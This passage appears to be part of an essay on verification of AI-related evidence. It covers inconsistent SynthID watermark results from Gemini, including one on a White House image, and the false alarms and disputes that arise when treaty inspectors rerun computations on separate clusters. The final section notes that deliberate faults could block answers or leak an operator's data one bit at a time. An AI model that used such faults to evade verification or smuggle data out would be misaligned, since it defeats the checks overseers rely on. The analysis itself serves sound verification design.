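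- In the third, it reported that SynthID showed the image was not made with Google's AI.

Another official had posted a version in which the activist looked calm, and the White House did not dispute that it had altered the picture. But nobody outside Google could tell whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third answer had missed a real watermark, and Google could not reproduce the first.

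*Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) reported a possible source of such errors in July. When a user uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini appeared to keep returning the result for the first file. That would be a fault in the chatbot that reports the result, not in the watermark. It may not explain the White House case.

A photographer's report to Google describes the opposite conflict to the one in the experiment. According to Tellerrandstories (2026), Gemini reported a SynthID watermark in a genuine photograph with a valid record from Adobe. The account is self-published and relies on the photographer's own log. If it is right, automatically comparing the two signals would have flagged a real photograph as a fake with a misleading record.

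Signals can also seem to disagree even when every tool works as designed. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that Gemini recognises only content from Google's AI tools, even though other companies now use SynthID. Gemini may therefore find nothing in an OpenAI image that OpenAI's checker identifies correctly.

### When the checks disagree

Each extra layer gives investigators another chance to catch cheating, but it is also another source of false alarms. Suppose inspectors rerun 300 records a day and ordinary faults cause a mismatch in 0.1% of honest ones. They would see about 110 false alarms a year. The fault rate is invented, but hardware failures are common in large data centres. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

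A mismatch does not show whether a government cheated, a chip failed or the checking software gave a wrong result. If inspectors readily accept technical excuses, a government can use them to hide cheating, but the treaty will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. The two sides would need to learn which false alarms are common and agree in advance on how to investigate, but the draft does not work out that procedure.

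Using more suppliers also means more work. The three clusters need separate hardware and software, and somebody has to vet each supply chain. Engineers then have to make the different machines produce identical answers, since any mismatch stops the release and starts an investigation.

This rule protects the operator's secrets, but it also lets any party block an answer by making its own cluster disagree. The inspector's cluster could use deliberate faults to leak the operator's data one bit at a time, so the two sides would have to limit how many faults they tolerate. A majority vote would remove the veto, but the operator would then have to accept the release of answers its own cluster had rejected.
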